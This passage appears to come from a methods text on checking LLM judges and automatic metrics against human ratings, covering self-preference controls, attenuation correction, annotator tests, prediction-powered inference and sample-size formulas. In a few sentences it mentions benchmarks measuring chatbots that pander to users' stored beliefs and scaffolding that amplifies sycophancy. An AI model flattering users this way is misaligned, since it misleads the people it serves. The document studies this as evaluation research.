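Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations with a control. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's, and measured the probability that the judge chose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer that was also worse than the reference. If a judge chooses its own bad answers 50% of the time and other models' bad answers 45% of the time, only the extra five percentage points are self-preference.

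The researchers reran four earlier studies with this control. Across 37,448 comparisons, it accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, but only 0.3 percentage points remained after subtracting the control. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the average was 65.4%, and 23.3 points remained. About half of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

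The findings held when the team used only replacement answers with the same mistake as the judge's, which addresses the objection that two wrong answers may not be equally convincing. The evidence is weaker for open-ended tasks such as translation, because other language models decided which answer was better. The 89.6% figure doesn't make the judges reliable, since a judge that often chooses wrong answers is unreliable whoever wrote them. It does change the remedy, because hiding the author or using a judge from another company won't help much if the judge can't tell which answer is right.

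### A missing dimension

*Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025) compared two automatic scores, FFD and Sync-C, with people's opinions of animated faces in conversation. FFD measures how far the facial movements are from those of real people, so lower is better. Sync-C measures how well the lips match the speech, so higher is better. Five people compared each pair of 20-second videos on a scale from "much prefer A" to "much prefer B". The rank correlation with their preferences for overall lifelikeness was 0.41 for FFD and −0.22 for Sync-C.

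These figures suggest that people tended to prefer faces with worse lip-sync scores, but the signs are ambiguous. The paper doesn't explain how it calculated the score differences, or whether it reversed FFD so that a positive difference meant an improvement. If it didn't reverse FFD, the opposite signs would mean that both scores agreed with people's preferences or that both disagreed.

A comparison of two models supports the first reading. People preferred Model A to Model B, but in a separate test Model A's design had a worse Sync-C score than Model B's (1.95 against 2.48) and a better FFD (0.17 against 0.26). Lifelikeness also depends on expressions, head movements and how a face behaves while listening, none of which Sync-C measures, so this result doesn't mean that people dislike good lip-sync.

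To check whether an automatic score leaves out something people care about, a researcher can ask raters two questions, one about their overall preference and one about the specific quality the score is meant to measure. If the score agrees much better with answers to the second question, it probably measures that quality reasonably well but misses other things that matter to people.

Hwang and colleagues ran this test on the four metrics in their benchmark. Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question, and answer recall is the share of necessary points that a report covers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims, and citation recall is the share of claims with full support. Experts rated the reports on each quality and then ranked them by overall preference. They chose questions in or near their field in one setting and wrote questions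 on topics they knew intimately in the other. The table shows how often each metric and the experts gave the same result for a pair of reports, counting a tie as a result.

| Metric | Chosen questions: overall preference | Chosen questions: same quality | Own questions: overall preference | Own questions: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
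| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

Agreement for answer recall more than doubled when raters were asked about the same quality the metric measures, rather than their overall preference. Compared only with overall preference, the metric would have looked worse than guessing. But the samples were small, with 60 comparisons on chosen questions and 75 on the experts' own. In a larger experiment with 600 comparisons, answer recall matched overall preference 47.3% of the time, so the gain may be smaller than it appears in the table.

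Citation precision hardly changed, apparently because the experts and the judge model checked different claims in the reports. When both checked the same claims in a follow-up, agreement rose to 75% for citation precision and 69% for citation recall. Two people, or a person and a proxy, can therefore seem to disagree about a quality because they looked at different parts of an answer.

An automatic score can also give weight to something that people mostly ignore. In Fan and colleagues' study, a quarter of the automatic score was for how easy a slide was to edit. Slides made with the specialised tools usually lacked *connectors*, the lines that stay attached to boxes when a user moves the boxes. These tools lowered the average score in three of five comparisons, but people preferred the resulting slides in most matchups. They saw a summary of each slide's editable objects, but probably paid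 more attention to how the slide looked. Someone who has to revise the slide later might agree with the automatic score.

This disagreement did not show in the overall correlation. Across the ten combinations of model, software and tools, average scores correlated at 0.958 with the ranking from people's choices. That correlation mostly reflected differences between the models, so it is weak evidence that the judge scores the tools as people would.

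Researchers can also check whether people value a quality before relying on a proxy for it. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) measured whether chatbots address needs that a user has implied but not stated. In one experiment, a model wrote answers with and without access to the rules for scoring useful suggestions at the end of a task. Leaving out ties, people preferred the answers written with the rules in 80% of 144 comparisons. This is good evidence that people like the behaviour the rules describe, but not that the judge model scores individual answers correctly.

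If an automatic score omits a dimension of quality, the omission does more harm when developers train a model to raise that score. In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, a survey of work on image generators, Yan and Cheng (2026) warn that automatic metrics capture only part of what users want and that optimising for them can widen the gap between the two.

### How noisy ratings make a proxy look worse

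Even a perfect proxy won't correlate perfectly with noisy human ratings. Suppose three people rate each item and their average has a reliability of 0.56. A proxy that measured item quality without error would correlate with that average at only √0.56, or about 0.75. A correlation of 0.50 is therefore about two-thirds of what a perfect proxy would achieve.

In 1904, Charles Spearman published a correction for this effect. Treat each score as a true score plus random error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance between proxy and human scores, but they increase the variance of both. The observed correlation is therefore the correlation between the true scores, multiplied by √(human reliability × proxy reliability). Rearranging gives the *correction for attenuation*:

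**underlying correlation = observed correlation / √(human reliability × proxy reliability)**

With an observed correlation of 0.50, a human reliability of 0.56 and a proxy reliability of 0.90, the underlying correlation is 0.50 / √(0.56 × 0.90), or about 0.70. The next table shows how the observed correlation for the same proxy would change with the number of raters, if a single rating has a reliability of 0.30.

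| Raters per item | Reliability of the average | Observed correlation of this proxy | Highest possible correlation for any proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Two papers could therefore report correlations of 0.36 and 0.60 for equally good proxies, simply because one used more raters.

The human reliability in the formula must be that of the scores used in the correlation. Using the single-rating reliability of 0.30 when the observed correlation came from three-person averages would give an underlying correlation of 0.96 and make a mediocre proxy look almost perfect. If the same people rated every item, the right reliability is the consistency version of the ICC, which ignores differences in how harshly they rate.

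The proxy's reliability belongs in the formula only when estimating how well the proxy would do without its noise. A developer who plans to run a judge model once per answer will get scores that contain that noise, so correcting only for human error is more relevant. That gives 0.50 / √0.56, or 0.67.

The correction can mislead even when the reliabilities are correct. The most serious problem is an error that affects both the human ratings and the proxy. Suppose accuracy explains half the reliable variation in both sets of scores, a preference for a confident tone explains the other half, and accuracy and tone are unrelated. The corrected correlation would be 1.0, but the proxy would correlate with accuracy at no more than 0.71.

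The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 100 items, the 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.50 runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. After correction, it runs from about 0.47 to 0.89, even assuming the two reliabilities are known exactly. If a study underestimates the reliabilities, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, the maximum for a true correlation.

Finally, the formula treats differences in taste between raters as error. A corrected correlation of 0.70 describes how well the proxy follows the average opinion of a population. If that population contains two groups with opposite tastes, the proxy may be useless for predicting what either group likes.

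### Comparing a proxy with a human rater

Papers often judge an automatic score by whether it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. In Hwang and colleagues' 600-comparison experiment, two experts judged each pair of reports and gave the same result 55.0% of the time. The benchmark's overall score agreed with the experts 51.6% of the time, so by this test it looks almost as good as a person.

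But a proxy could score higher than 55.0%. An ideal one would match both experts whenever they agreed and one of them whenever they differed, which would give it 77.5% if each expert's judgment counts separately. The benchmark matched the experts on only 62.4% of the comparisons where they agreed, which were the clearer cases.

An automatic score can correlate with one person's ratings more strongly than a second person's ratings do and still not be a valid measure of quality. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.30, two people's ratings correlate at 0.30. An automatic score whose underlying correlation with item quality is 0.60 would correlate with one person's ratings at 0.60 × √0.30, or 0.33. This correlation is higher because it is lowered by only one person's rating errors, whereas the correlation between two people is lowered by both people's errors. A word count would also beat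 a human rater if answer length happened to correlate with quality at 0.60.

The less people agree with each other, the easier it is for a judge model to match their level of agreement. Suppose a study asks whether answers are acceptable. On clear cases, two people agree 95% of the time, and a judge model agrees with a person 80% of the time. On unclear cases, both rates are 50%.

| Share of clear cases | Two people agree | Judge and person agree | Gap |
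|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| 50% | 72.5% | 65% | 7.5 points |
| 25% | 61% | 57.5% | 4 points |

The judge is no better in the last row than in the first, but the unclear cases hide its mistakes unless the study reports results separately for clear and unclear items. The raters who sort items into these groups should not be the ones whose agreement the study measures. If two people's agreement defines the clear cases, as in Hwang and colleagues' analysis, they agree on 100% of those cases by definition, and any proxy will look poor by comparison.

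Agreement between people and agreement between the judge and people also need to be measured on the same items. In Fan and colleagues' study, people made 4,270 comparisons across 993 figures and 45 possible pairings of agents. If the comparisons were spread at random, only about 190 combinations of figure and pairing would have had two or more human judgments. Agreement between people could be measured only on those, while agreement between the judge and people could be measured on all 4,270 comparisons. If the smaller set happened to contain closer contests, people would look worse than the judge for that reason alone.

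People agree more with each other, and with an automatic metric, when the systems being compared clearly differ in quality. When Hwang and colleagues compared only three such systems, experts agreed more with each other and with the benchmark. Among the similar benchmarks they reviewed, one reported 84% agreement between people and 75% between its metric and people. Another reported 68.4% and 71.3%, so its metric agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other. The two benchmarks compared different systems, so we can't tell from these figures which has the better metric.

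Within-one agreement is especially weak evidence on short scales. Harfi and colleagues' judge marks each answer as a pass, a partial pass or a fail. If all three scores are equally common, chance alone would produce 33% exact agreement and 78% within-one agreement. A judge that called every answer a partial pass would reach 100% within-one agreement.

### Agreement on different grading scales

In the human part of Li and colleagues' study, 12 graduate students and six judge models scored 150 items on all three scales, with fractions allowed. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average judge score was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on the 0-to-10 scale and 0.840 on the 0-to-100 scale.

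The 0-to-5 scale had the highest agreement on four of the six sets of items, which slightly supports short scales, but each set had only 25 items. The scale also differs from an ordinary five-point rating because it starts at zero and allows scores such as 3.7.

Agreement varied much more between tasks than between scales. On the 0-to-5 scale, it was 0.905 for judging sentence similarity, but 0.582 for summaries and 0.517 for open-ended chatbot answers. Pooling all 150 items hid these differences, because a judge that can't rank chatbot answers may still give high scores to one kind of item and low scores to another.

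Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the weak result for chatbot answers. The average of the 12 students had a reliability of 0.90, while the average of the six judges had a reliability of 0.63 because the judges disagreed with each other. Correcting the result for attenuation gives about 0.69. This figure is rough because the formula is meant for ordinary correlations, but it suggests that the judges and the students would still differ if both panels were much larger.

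### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a fairer contest between a judge model and a human rater, in which both try to match the same group of other people. The test has five steps:

1. At least three people and the judge rate the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and measures how close that person and the judge each come to the remaining people on every item. For five-point ratings, the measure is the square root of the average squared gap.
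3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. The researcher subtracts an allowance from the person's share because human ratings cost more, then tests whether the judge's share is significantly higher than what remains. The suggested allowance is 0.10 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.20 for experts.
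5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the judge gives a 4 to the rice answer, which three people scored 3, 4 and 5. Leaving out the third person's score leaves 3 and 4. The judge's distance from them is √((1 + 0)/2), or 0.71, and the third person's is √((4 + 1)/2), or 1.58, so the judge wins. It also wins against the first person and ties with the second, who also gave a 4.

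The allowance lets a judge pass while doing somewhat worse than people. For example, with enough items, a judge compared with experts could pass if it was at least as close on 60% of items while the experts were at least as close on 75%.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on six language models from 2024 and ten datasets, three of which used ratings from 1 to 5. These are the results when the models received instructions but no examples:

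| Task | Human raters | Allowance | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the star rating from a restaurant review | 10 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| Rate the quality of prompts | 13 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Rate summaries on four qualities | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |

In a smaller analysis with 100 items at a time, adding four rated examples to the instructions allowed two models to pass the test on the summaries. The examples probably helped the models use the scale as the experts did.

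Measuring raters by their closeness to other people rewards typical scores as well as good judgment. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that gave each item its average human score would be at least as close as any left-out person on every item. A person with unusual standards or tastes is at a disadvantage, even if their ratings are consistent and well informed.

On the summaries, closeness to the experts and correlation with them ranked two models in opposite orders. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.54, and Mistral 7B's at only 0.12, but Mistral was at least as close as a left-out expert on 62% of items, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven distribution of scores. When most summaries get similar scores, a model can stay close to people by giving the common score to nearly everything. Neither model passed the test,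 but anyone using it should also check the correlation.

Calderon and colleagues also warn that a researcher could help a judge pass by choosing weak human raters. They advise reporting how well the raters agree and, if agreement is low, using more items and an allowance below 0.10.

### A version for crowds

The original test requires the same people to rate all the items, which rarely happens in crowd studies. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's rating, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. The judge passes if the test rules out, at the 5% level, an increase in disagreement of more than a tenth. For example, if human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56.

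The test becomes easier to pass when people agree poorly with each other. Replacing one of three human ratings with the judge's changes two of the three pairs, and the third still compares two people. By a rough calculation, the judge needs an alpha with people of about 0.54 when human alpha is 0.60, but only 0.08 when human alpha is 0.20. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that rated at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.10. They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.20.

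Omar and colleagues tested 18 judge models, including recent ones, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When told to reason step by step, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. The figure rose to 47% when each judge could use the best of up to five prompting methods, which also gave it more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method.

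The task mattered more than how closely the human raters agreed. Every judge failed on a dataset about loneliness, where human alpha was 0.90 and replacing one human rating with a judge's cut it to 0.61 at best. Human alpha was only 0.28 on pairs of chatbot answers, but replacing one rating with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised it to 0.33.

One image dataset had known correct labels, so the team could check whether the judges that passed the test were also accurate. People labelled 94% of its images correctly on average. Of the nine combinations of judge and prompting method that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This strongly supports the test on a task where people are usually right. But in Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers found the fewest errors in confident answers, which actually contained the most. A judge model with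 the same weakness could pass the test because its mistakes would match the crowdworkers' mistakes.

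## Testing whether a difference in scores is a difference people prefer

A developer uses a judge model to score two systems' answers to 2,200 prompts on the five-point scale that human raters use. System A scores 0.30 points higher than system B on average, and the developer wants to know whether people prefer it. The lead could come from random error, a bias in A's favour or a difference that people like. Telling these apart takes some human ratings, but far fewer than 2,200.

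### The steps of the test

1. Score all the answers again with the proxy, several times if its output varies, and average the runs. If A's lead changes direction from run to run, it may be only noise.
2. Subtract B's proxy score from A's on each prompt and calculate an interval for the average difference. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error is 1.0/√2,200, or 0.021, and the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 0.34.
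3. Decide how small a human difference would still matter, before seeing any ratings.
4. Draw a random sample of the prompts and have people rate both answers to each, without knowing which system wrote which or how the proxy scored them.
5. Estimate the human difference, with an interval, from the ratings and the proxy scores together.

Subtracting one system's score from the other's on each prompt removes the variation caused by some prompts being hard for both. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) found, across six sets of machine translations, that having people score the two systems on different inputs raised the variance of the human estimate by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. The usual formula for the interval works well with 2,200 prompts. For samples under 100, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*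 (Arawjo, 2026) warns against bootstrap intervals, which were too narrow in most of its simulations.

The developer might decide that 0.15 points is the smallest difference in average human ratings that matters. The difference would be that size if A's answer scored one point higher on 15 of every 100 prompts and the two answers tied on the rest.

The sample has to be random because the method assumes that the proxy makes the same kinds of error on rated and unrated prompts. If the judge overrates A's long answers and people rate only short ones, the developer can't detect that error from the ratings. A developer who wants extra ratings on difficult prompts can sample them more often, but must then give each of those ratings less weight in the averages.

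If raters also say which answer they prefer, the same calculations work for their choices, with A counted as 1, a tie as 0 and B as −1.

### Combining the proxy with a few human ratings

In this invented example, people rate both answers to 200 of the prompts. On those, A leads by 0.28 points in the judge's scores but by only 0.05 in people's ratings. On the 2,000 prompts that people didn't rate, A leads by 0.30 in the judge's scores.

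The human ratings alone give an unbiased estimate of 0.05, but it comes from only 200 prompts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to add the information in the other 2,000 without adding the judge's bias. Let *H* be the human difference on a prompt (A's rating minus B's) and *F* the proxy's difference. On every prompt, *H* = *F* + (*H* − *F*), so the same is true of the averages. The average of *F* is cheap to estimate from the unrated prompts, and the average of *H* − *F* needs only the rated ones:

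**human difference ≈ average *F* on unrated prompts + average (*H* − *F*) on rated prompts**

If the proxy overrates A by a constant amount, that amount raises the first average and lowers the second equally, so it cancels. The two averages sum to 0.30 + (0.05 − 0.28), or 0.07.

The two averages come from separate prompts, so their variances add. With *N* unrated and *n* rated prompts:

**standard error = √(variance of *F* / *N* + variance of (*H* − *F*) / *n*)**

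If the standard deviation is 1.0 for *F* and 1.1 for *H* − *F*, the standard error is √(1.0²/2,000 + 1.1²/200), or 0.081. The 95% interval is 0.07 ± 0.16, or −0.09 to 0.23.

The human differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, so the human ratings alone would give a standard error of 1.2/√200, or 0.085. Using the judge therefore saves little rating work, since 220 rated prompts without it would give the same precision as 200 with it. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 values of *H* − *F*, so scoring another 20,000 prompts with the judge would barely reduce it.

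Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this calculation was already known in survey statistics as the difference estimator. They assume that the rated items were not used to build the predictor. A developer who adjusts the judge's instructions until the judge matches the 200 ratings breaks this assumption, and the judge will then look more accurate on those prompts than on the others.

The method also needs adapting when people and metrics score different things. In search evaluation, people judge single documents, while the metric scores the whole list of results for a query. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to that case and tests it on a public benchmark and a live comparison of two versions of a product.

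### Giving a weak proxy less weight

A poor proxy can make the estimate worse than human ratings alone, because subtracting an erratic score from each rating adds variance. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying every proxy score by a weight that depends on how well the proxy tracks the ratings. A weight of 0 removes the proxy from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original method.

The standard deviations in the example imply a correlation of 0.51 between the human and proxy differences, which makes the best weight about 0.56. With that weight, the estimate is 0.56 × 0.30 + (0.05 − 0.56 × 0.28), or 0.06, with a standard error of 0.074. The 200 rated prompts now give the same precision as about 263 would without the judge, up from 220.

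The weight matters more if people rate a larger share of the prompts:

| Rated and unrated prompts | Human ratings alone | Prediction-powered, no weighting | Prediction-powered, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 2,000 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| 1,000 and 1,200 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.035 |

With 1,000 rated prompts, the unweighted method has a larger standard error than the human ratings it was meant to improve. The best weight avoids this, but the researcher must estimate it from the data. Gao and colleagues note that using the same ratings to estimate both the weight and the standard error can make the interval too narrow.

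### How much human rating a proxy saves

With the best weight, and far more unrated than rated prompts, the saving has a simple formula:

**share of human ratings saved ≈ (correlation between *H* and *F*)²**

A correlation of 0.51 reduces the number of ratings needed by about a quarter, and a correlation of 0.71 reduces it by half. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb for estimating an average, and finds that its formulas match simulations well except with fewer than 20 rated items.

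The relevant correlation is between the judge's score differences and the human raters' score differences, rather than between their scores. A judge's scores may correlate well with human ratings because both are high on easy prompts and low on hard ones. Subtracting answer B's score from answer A's on the same prompt removes that variation, and the difference that remains may be a poor predictor of which answer people prefer.

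In an earlier paper, *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) developed a similar estimator for the average quality of one system, and proved that no unbiased estimator using the same metric could guarantee a lower variance. They tested it on about 10,000 crowdworker judgments of summaries and answers to questions. With metrics of the time, such as BLEU and ROUGE, it reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%.

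Weak metrics and noisy ratings both limited how many ratings could be saved. Chaganty and colleagues' formula implies that the share of ratings saved is the squared correlation between the metric and true item quality, multiplied by the reliability of a single rating. For the overall quality of summaries, rater error had as much variance as real differences between summaries, so reliability was 0.50 and even a perfect metric could have saved only half the ratings.

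Chaganty and colleagues reduced the noise by asking workers to correct each summary and measuring how much of the text they changed. Rater variance, relative to the real differences between summaries, was about a third of what it was for ratings of overall quality. But a correction cost about 40 cents and a rating about 15, so ratings were probably still better value. The ratings used a three-point scale because five points had increased the variance between raters. A longer scale also increases the real differences in scores, so the higher variance isn't a strong argument against five points.

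Gao and colleagues used the saving to compare metrics. Their *prediction-powered saving ratio* is the squared correlation between human and metric differences, averaged over all pairs of systems. A ratio of 0.40 means that a metric would reduce the number of human ratings needed by about 40%. They calculated the ratio for 25 to 35 metrics on each of the six translation datasets, which came from competitions held between 2022 and 2024.

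In simulated studies with 20 to 200 rated inputs and 800 unrated ones, MetricX, a metric trained to predict human ratings, narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU did. Ranking metrics by how much rating work they saved also gave a substantially different order from ranking them by how well they order whole systems. These rankings can differ because a metric can order the systems correctly without tracking which system did better on each sentence. Even a metric that is negatively correlated with human ratings can save work, since the method gives it a negative weight, but nobody should use it alone.

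Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation is at least 0.4, where each human rating is as informative as about 1.5 ratings without the judge, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the example falls between these thresholds, at 0.26. The decision also depends on cost. A 24% saving on 200 crowdworker ratings may not justify a more complicated analysis, but the same saving on ratings from doctors probably would.

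### Why the proxy's own significance test isn't enough

A's lead of 0.30 in the judge's scores is 14 times its standard error. That rules out chance in the choice of prompts as the explanation, but a significance test on proxy scores can't detect bias in the proxy, because a bias in A's favour would raise A's scores just as a real advantage would.

Arawjo's simulations suggest that close agreement between the judge and people is a weak defence of such tests, though researchers often rely on it. With five-point scores, biased judges produced the most false positives when quadratically weighted kappa or ICC(2,1) was around 0.80 to 0.90, which many papers would call almost perfect agreement. The false-positive rate returned to its intended level only above 0.99.

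A likely explanation is that random error hides bias. Suppose two systems are equally good, but the judge scores A 0.1 points too high, which barely affects agreement on individual answers. If the differences between the judge's scores for the two systems have a standard deviation of 1.0, a test on 2,200 prompts will almost always show a significant advantage for A. If the judge is more erratic and the standard deviation is 2.0, this will happen about 65% of the time. The more consistent judge is better in most ways, but its small bias is more likely to produce a significant result.

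The same problem occurs in real evaluations. Gao and colleagues calculated 95% intervals from the scores of GEMBA, a metric that uses a language model, without human correction. The intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference in human ratings only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals from the same metric contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

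Arawjo concludes that nobody should run a significance test on uncorrected judge scores. That is right for a paper claiming that people prefer system A, but a developer who only needs to pick one of two systems may sometimes do better with those scores than with a small human study. Wei and Jia (2021) argue this in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, where they treat human ratings as unbiased but highly variable and automatic metrics as biased but stable.

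Wei and Jia examined 1,324 pairs of translation systems from 2016 to 2019. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare an output with a reference text, picked the better system about as often as a human evaluation with 600 judgments per system. Even with unlimited test items, it would have picked the wrong system in about 9% of these pairs, and in 34% of 136 pairs of summarisation systems. Better metrics now exist, but this gap shows that a proxy's success on one task is poor evidence that it will succeed on another.

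If the true difference in human ratings is 0.05 points in A's favor, 200 human ratings will put A ahead only about 72% of the time, while the judge will almost always do so. But the judge overrates A by about 0.23 points, so it would also put A ahead if people slightly preferred B. Its consistency is useful only if its bias is smaller than the difference in question, and the developer needs human ratings to check that.

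### The limits of a correlation across eight models

Another common defence of a proxy is that it ranks models as people do. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how 18 chatbots misuse stored information about their users. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 or more counted as failures. To check the results, six people gave 150 ratings covering eight of the models. The researchers used these ratings to estimate one human score per model, then correlated the human scores with the automatic failure rates.

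The correlation was −0.896 for responses that brought up irrelevant memories and −0.884 for responses that pandered to the user's stored beliefs. A good proxy should produce a negative correlation, because better models fail less often. Both correlations were statistically significant and are reasonable evidence that the benchmark can separate very good models from very bad ones.

They are much weaker evidence about any two similar models. With eight models, the 95% interval around −0.896 runs from about −0.98 to −0.52. A proxy can also correlate highly with human scores while putting many models with similar scores in the wrong order. If eight models have equally spaced human scores and a proxy swaps first with second, third with fourth, fifth with sixth and seventh with eighth, the correlation is still 0.90.

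The human ratings could not settle such comparisons either. Eight models make 28 pairs, so 150 ratings come to about five per pair. Pulipaka and colleagues say that the ratings are too few to measure the gaps between models. On irrelevant memories, for example, GLM-4.7 failed on 47.0% of test cases and Kimi-K2-Thinking on 49.5%. The correlation gives almost no evidence about which of these two models people would prefer.

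Small sets of models can't rule out a relationship. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.16 across six models, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.85 to 0.70, and rightly calls the result inconclusive. It calculates that a study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.50.

### How many judgments a small preference needs

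Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple formula for studies in which people choose between two answers. For a 90% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level:

**judgments needed ≈ 2.63 / (share choosing A − 0.5)²**

| Share choosing A | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 55% | 1,050 |
| 52% | 6,600 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed. These figures leave out ties, so if 30% of judgments are ties, detecting a 55% preference takes about 1,500 judgments in total. They also hold only if the judgments are independent, which they won't be if a few people supply most of them.

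Lee applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes that weren't ties, six had a winner with no more than 60% of the votes. A typical pair in that group needed about 500 votes for a reliable result. Differences were easier to detect on MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of prompts, because preferences varied less from prompt to prompt. A developer can make differences easier to detect by choosing prompts carefully, but the result then applies only to prompts of that kind.

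Lee recommends estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and putting it into the formula. In one of the paper's examples, A wins 56% of 50 judgments, so the formula gives 731 judgments for the full study. But the 95% interval around that 56% runs from about 42% to 70%, so the full study could need 66 judgments or many thousands. It is safer to put the smallest difference that matters into the formula and use the pilot to find problems with the instructions.

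For differences in ratings, the equivalent formula is:

**prompts needed ≈ 10.5 × (standard deviation of *H* / smallest difference that matters)²**

With a standard deviation of 1.2 and a smallest difference of 0.15, the developer needs about 670 rated prompts. Using a proxy with the best weight reduces this number by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation.

Large samples would be necessary even if raters were more careful. Wei and Jia estimated that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 judgments, even from raters who made no random errors. The five best Chinese-to-English systems in a 2019 competition were less than three points apart.

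### Three possible verdicts

Once the developer has an interval for the human difference, they compare it with zero and with the smallest difference that matters to reach one of three verdicts. The proxy is *misleading* if the whole interval lies below the smallest difference that matters, because people either prefer B or see no advantage in A worth acting on. *People prefer A* if the whole interval lies above zero and its upper end is at least the smallest difference that matters. Otherwise, the result is *undecided*.

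| 95% interval for the human difference | Verdict if 0.15 is the smallest difference that matters |
|---|---|
| 0.08 to 0.32 | People prefer A |
| −0.20 to −0.04 | The proxy is misleading, and people prefer B |
| −0.03 to 0.11 | The proxy is misleading, and A has no advantage that matters |
| −0.09 to 0.23 | Undecided |

The last row is the prediction-powered result from the example. An interval from 0.02 to 0.10 would also count as misleading, even though the proxy has the direction right, because people's preference for A would be too small to matter.

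The judge's lead is clearly not noise, even though the human difference isn't statistically significant. The lead's interval runs from 0.26 to 0.34, and the lead persisted across repeated runs. A human study this small would often miss a difference that matters. If the true human difference were 0.15, the 200 ratings alone would have only a 42% chance of producing a significant result.

The developer can test whether the judge and people disagree by looking at *H* − *F* directly. One result being significant and the other not doesn't establish that they disagree. On the 200 rated prompts, the average of *H* − *F* is −0.23 with a standard error of 0.078, so the 95% interval runs from −0.38 to −0.08. The ratings therefore show that the judge exaggerates A's lead, even though they can't yet show whether people prefer A. This comparison makes sense only because the judge and the raters use the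 same scale. If the judge scored answers out of 100, the developer would have to convert the scores before comparing its average difference with people's.

If the result is undecided, researchers need either more ratings or another basis for the decision, such as cost. If the proxy turns out to be misleading, the values to check for proxy bias are those of *H* − *F*.

### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

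An ordinary test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the systems are equally good, so failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. An *equivalence test* can show that any difference is too small to matter. It starts from the assumption that the systems differ, in either direction, by at least the smallest difference that matters, and checks whether the data contradict that.

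The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. With a limit of 0.15 points, one tests whether the data rule out an advantage for A of 0.15 or more, and the other does the same for B. If both advantages are ruled out at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the systems are equivalent for practical purposes. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.15 and 0.15. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end of it.

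The original example fails the test because its 90% interval, 0.07 ± 0.13 (−0.06 to 0.20), includes advantages for A that matter. If the developer collects ratings on 800 more prompts and the new estimate is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.035, the 90% interval becomes −0.02 to 0.10 and the systems pass. The 0.30-point lead in the judge's scores is then repeatable and statistically significant, but of no practical importance to these raters.

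Passing the test takes a large study. With human ratings alone and a standard deviation of 1.2, a study of two systems that people like equally would need about 690 rated prompts to have a 90% chance of passing with a limit of 0.15. If people preferred A by 0.05 points, which is still too little to matter, the study would need about 1,230. With a limit of 0.05, it would need more than 6,000 even if people liked the systems equally.

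Two systems can also pass when raters have strong but opposite tastes that cancel out, so a developer who plans to replace one system with the other should look at the spread of the differences too.

With only the original 200 ratings, a developer could have declared the systems equivalent using a limit of 0.25 but not 0.15. A developer who chose the limit after seeing the ratings could therefore have reached either conclusion.
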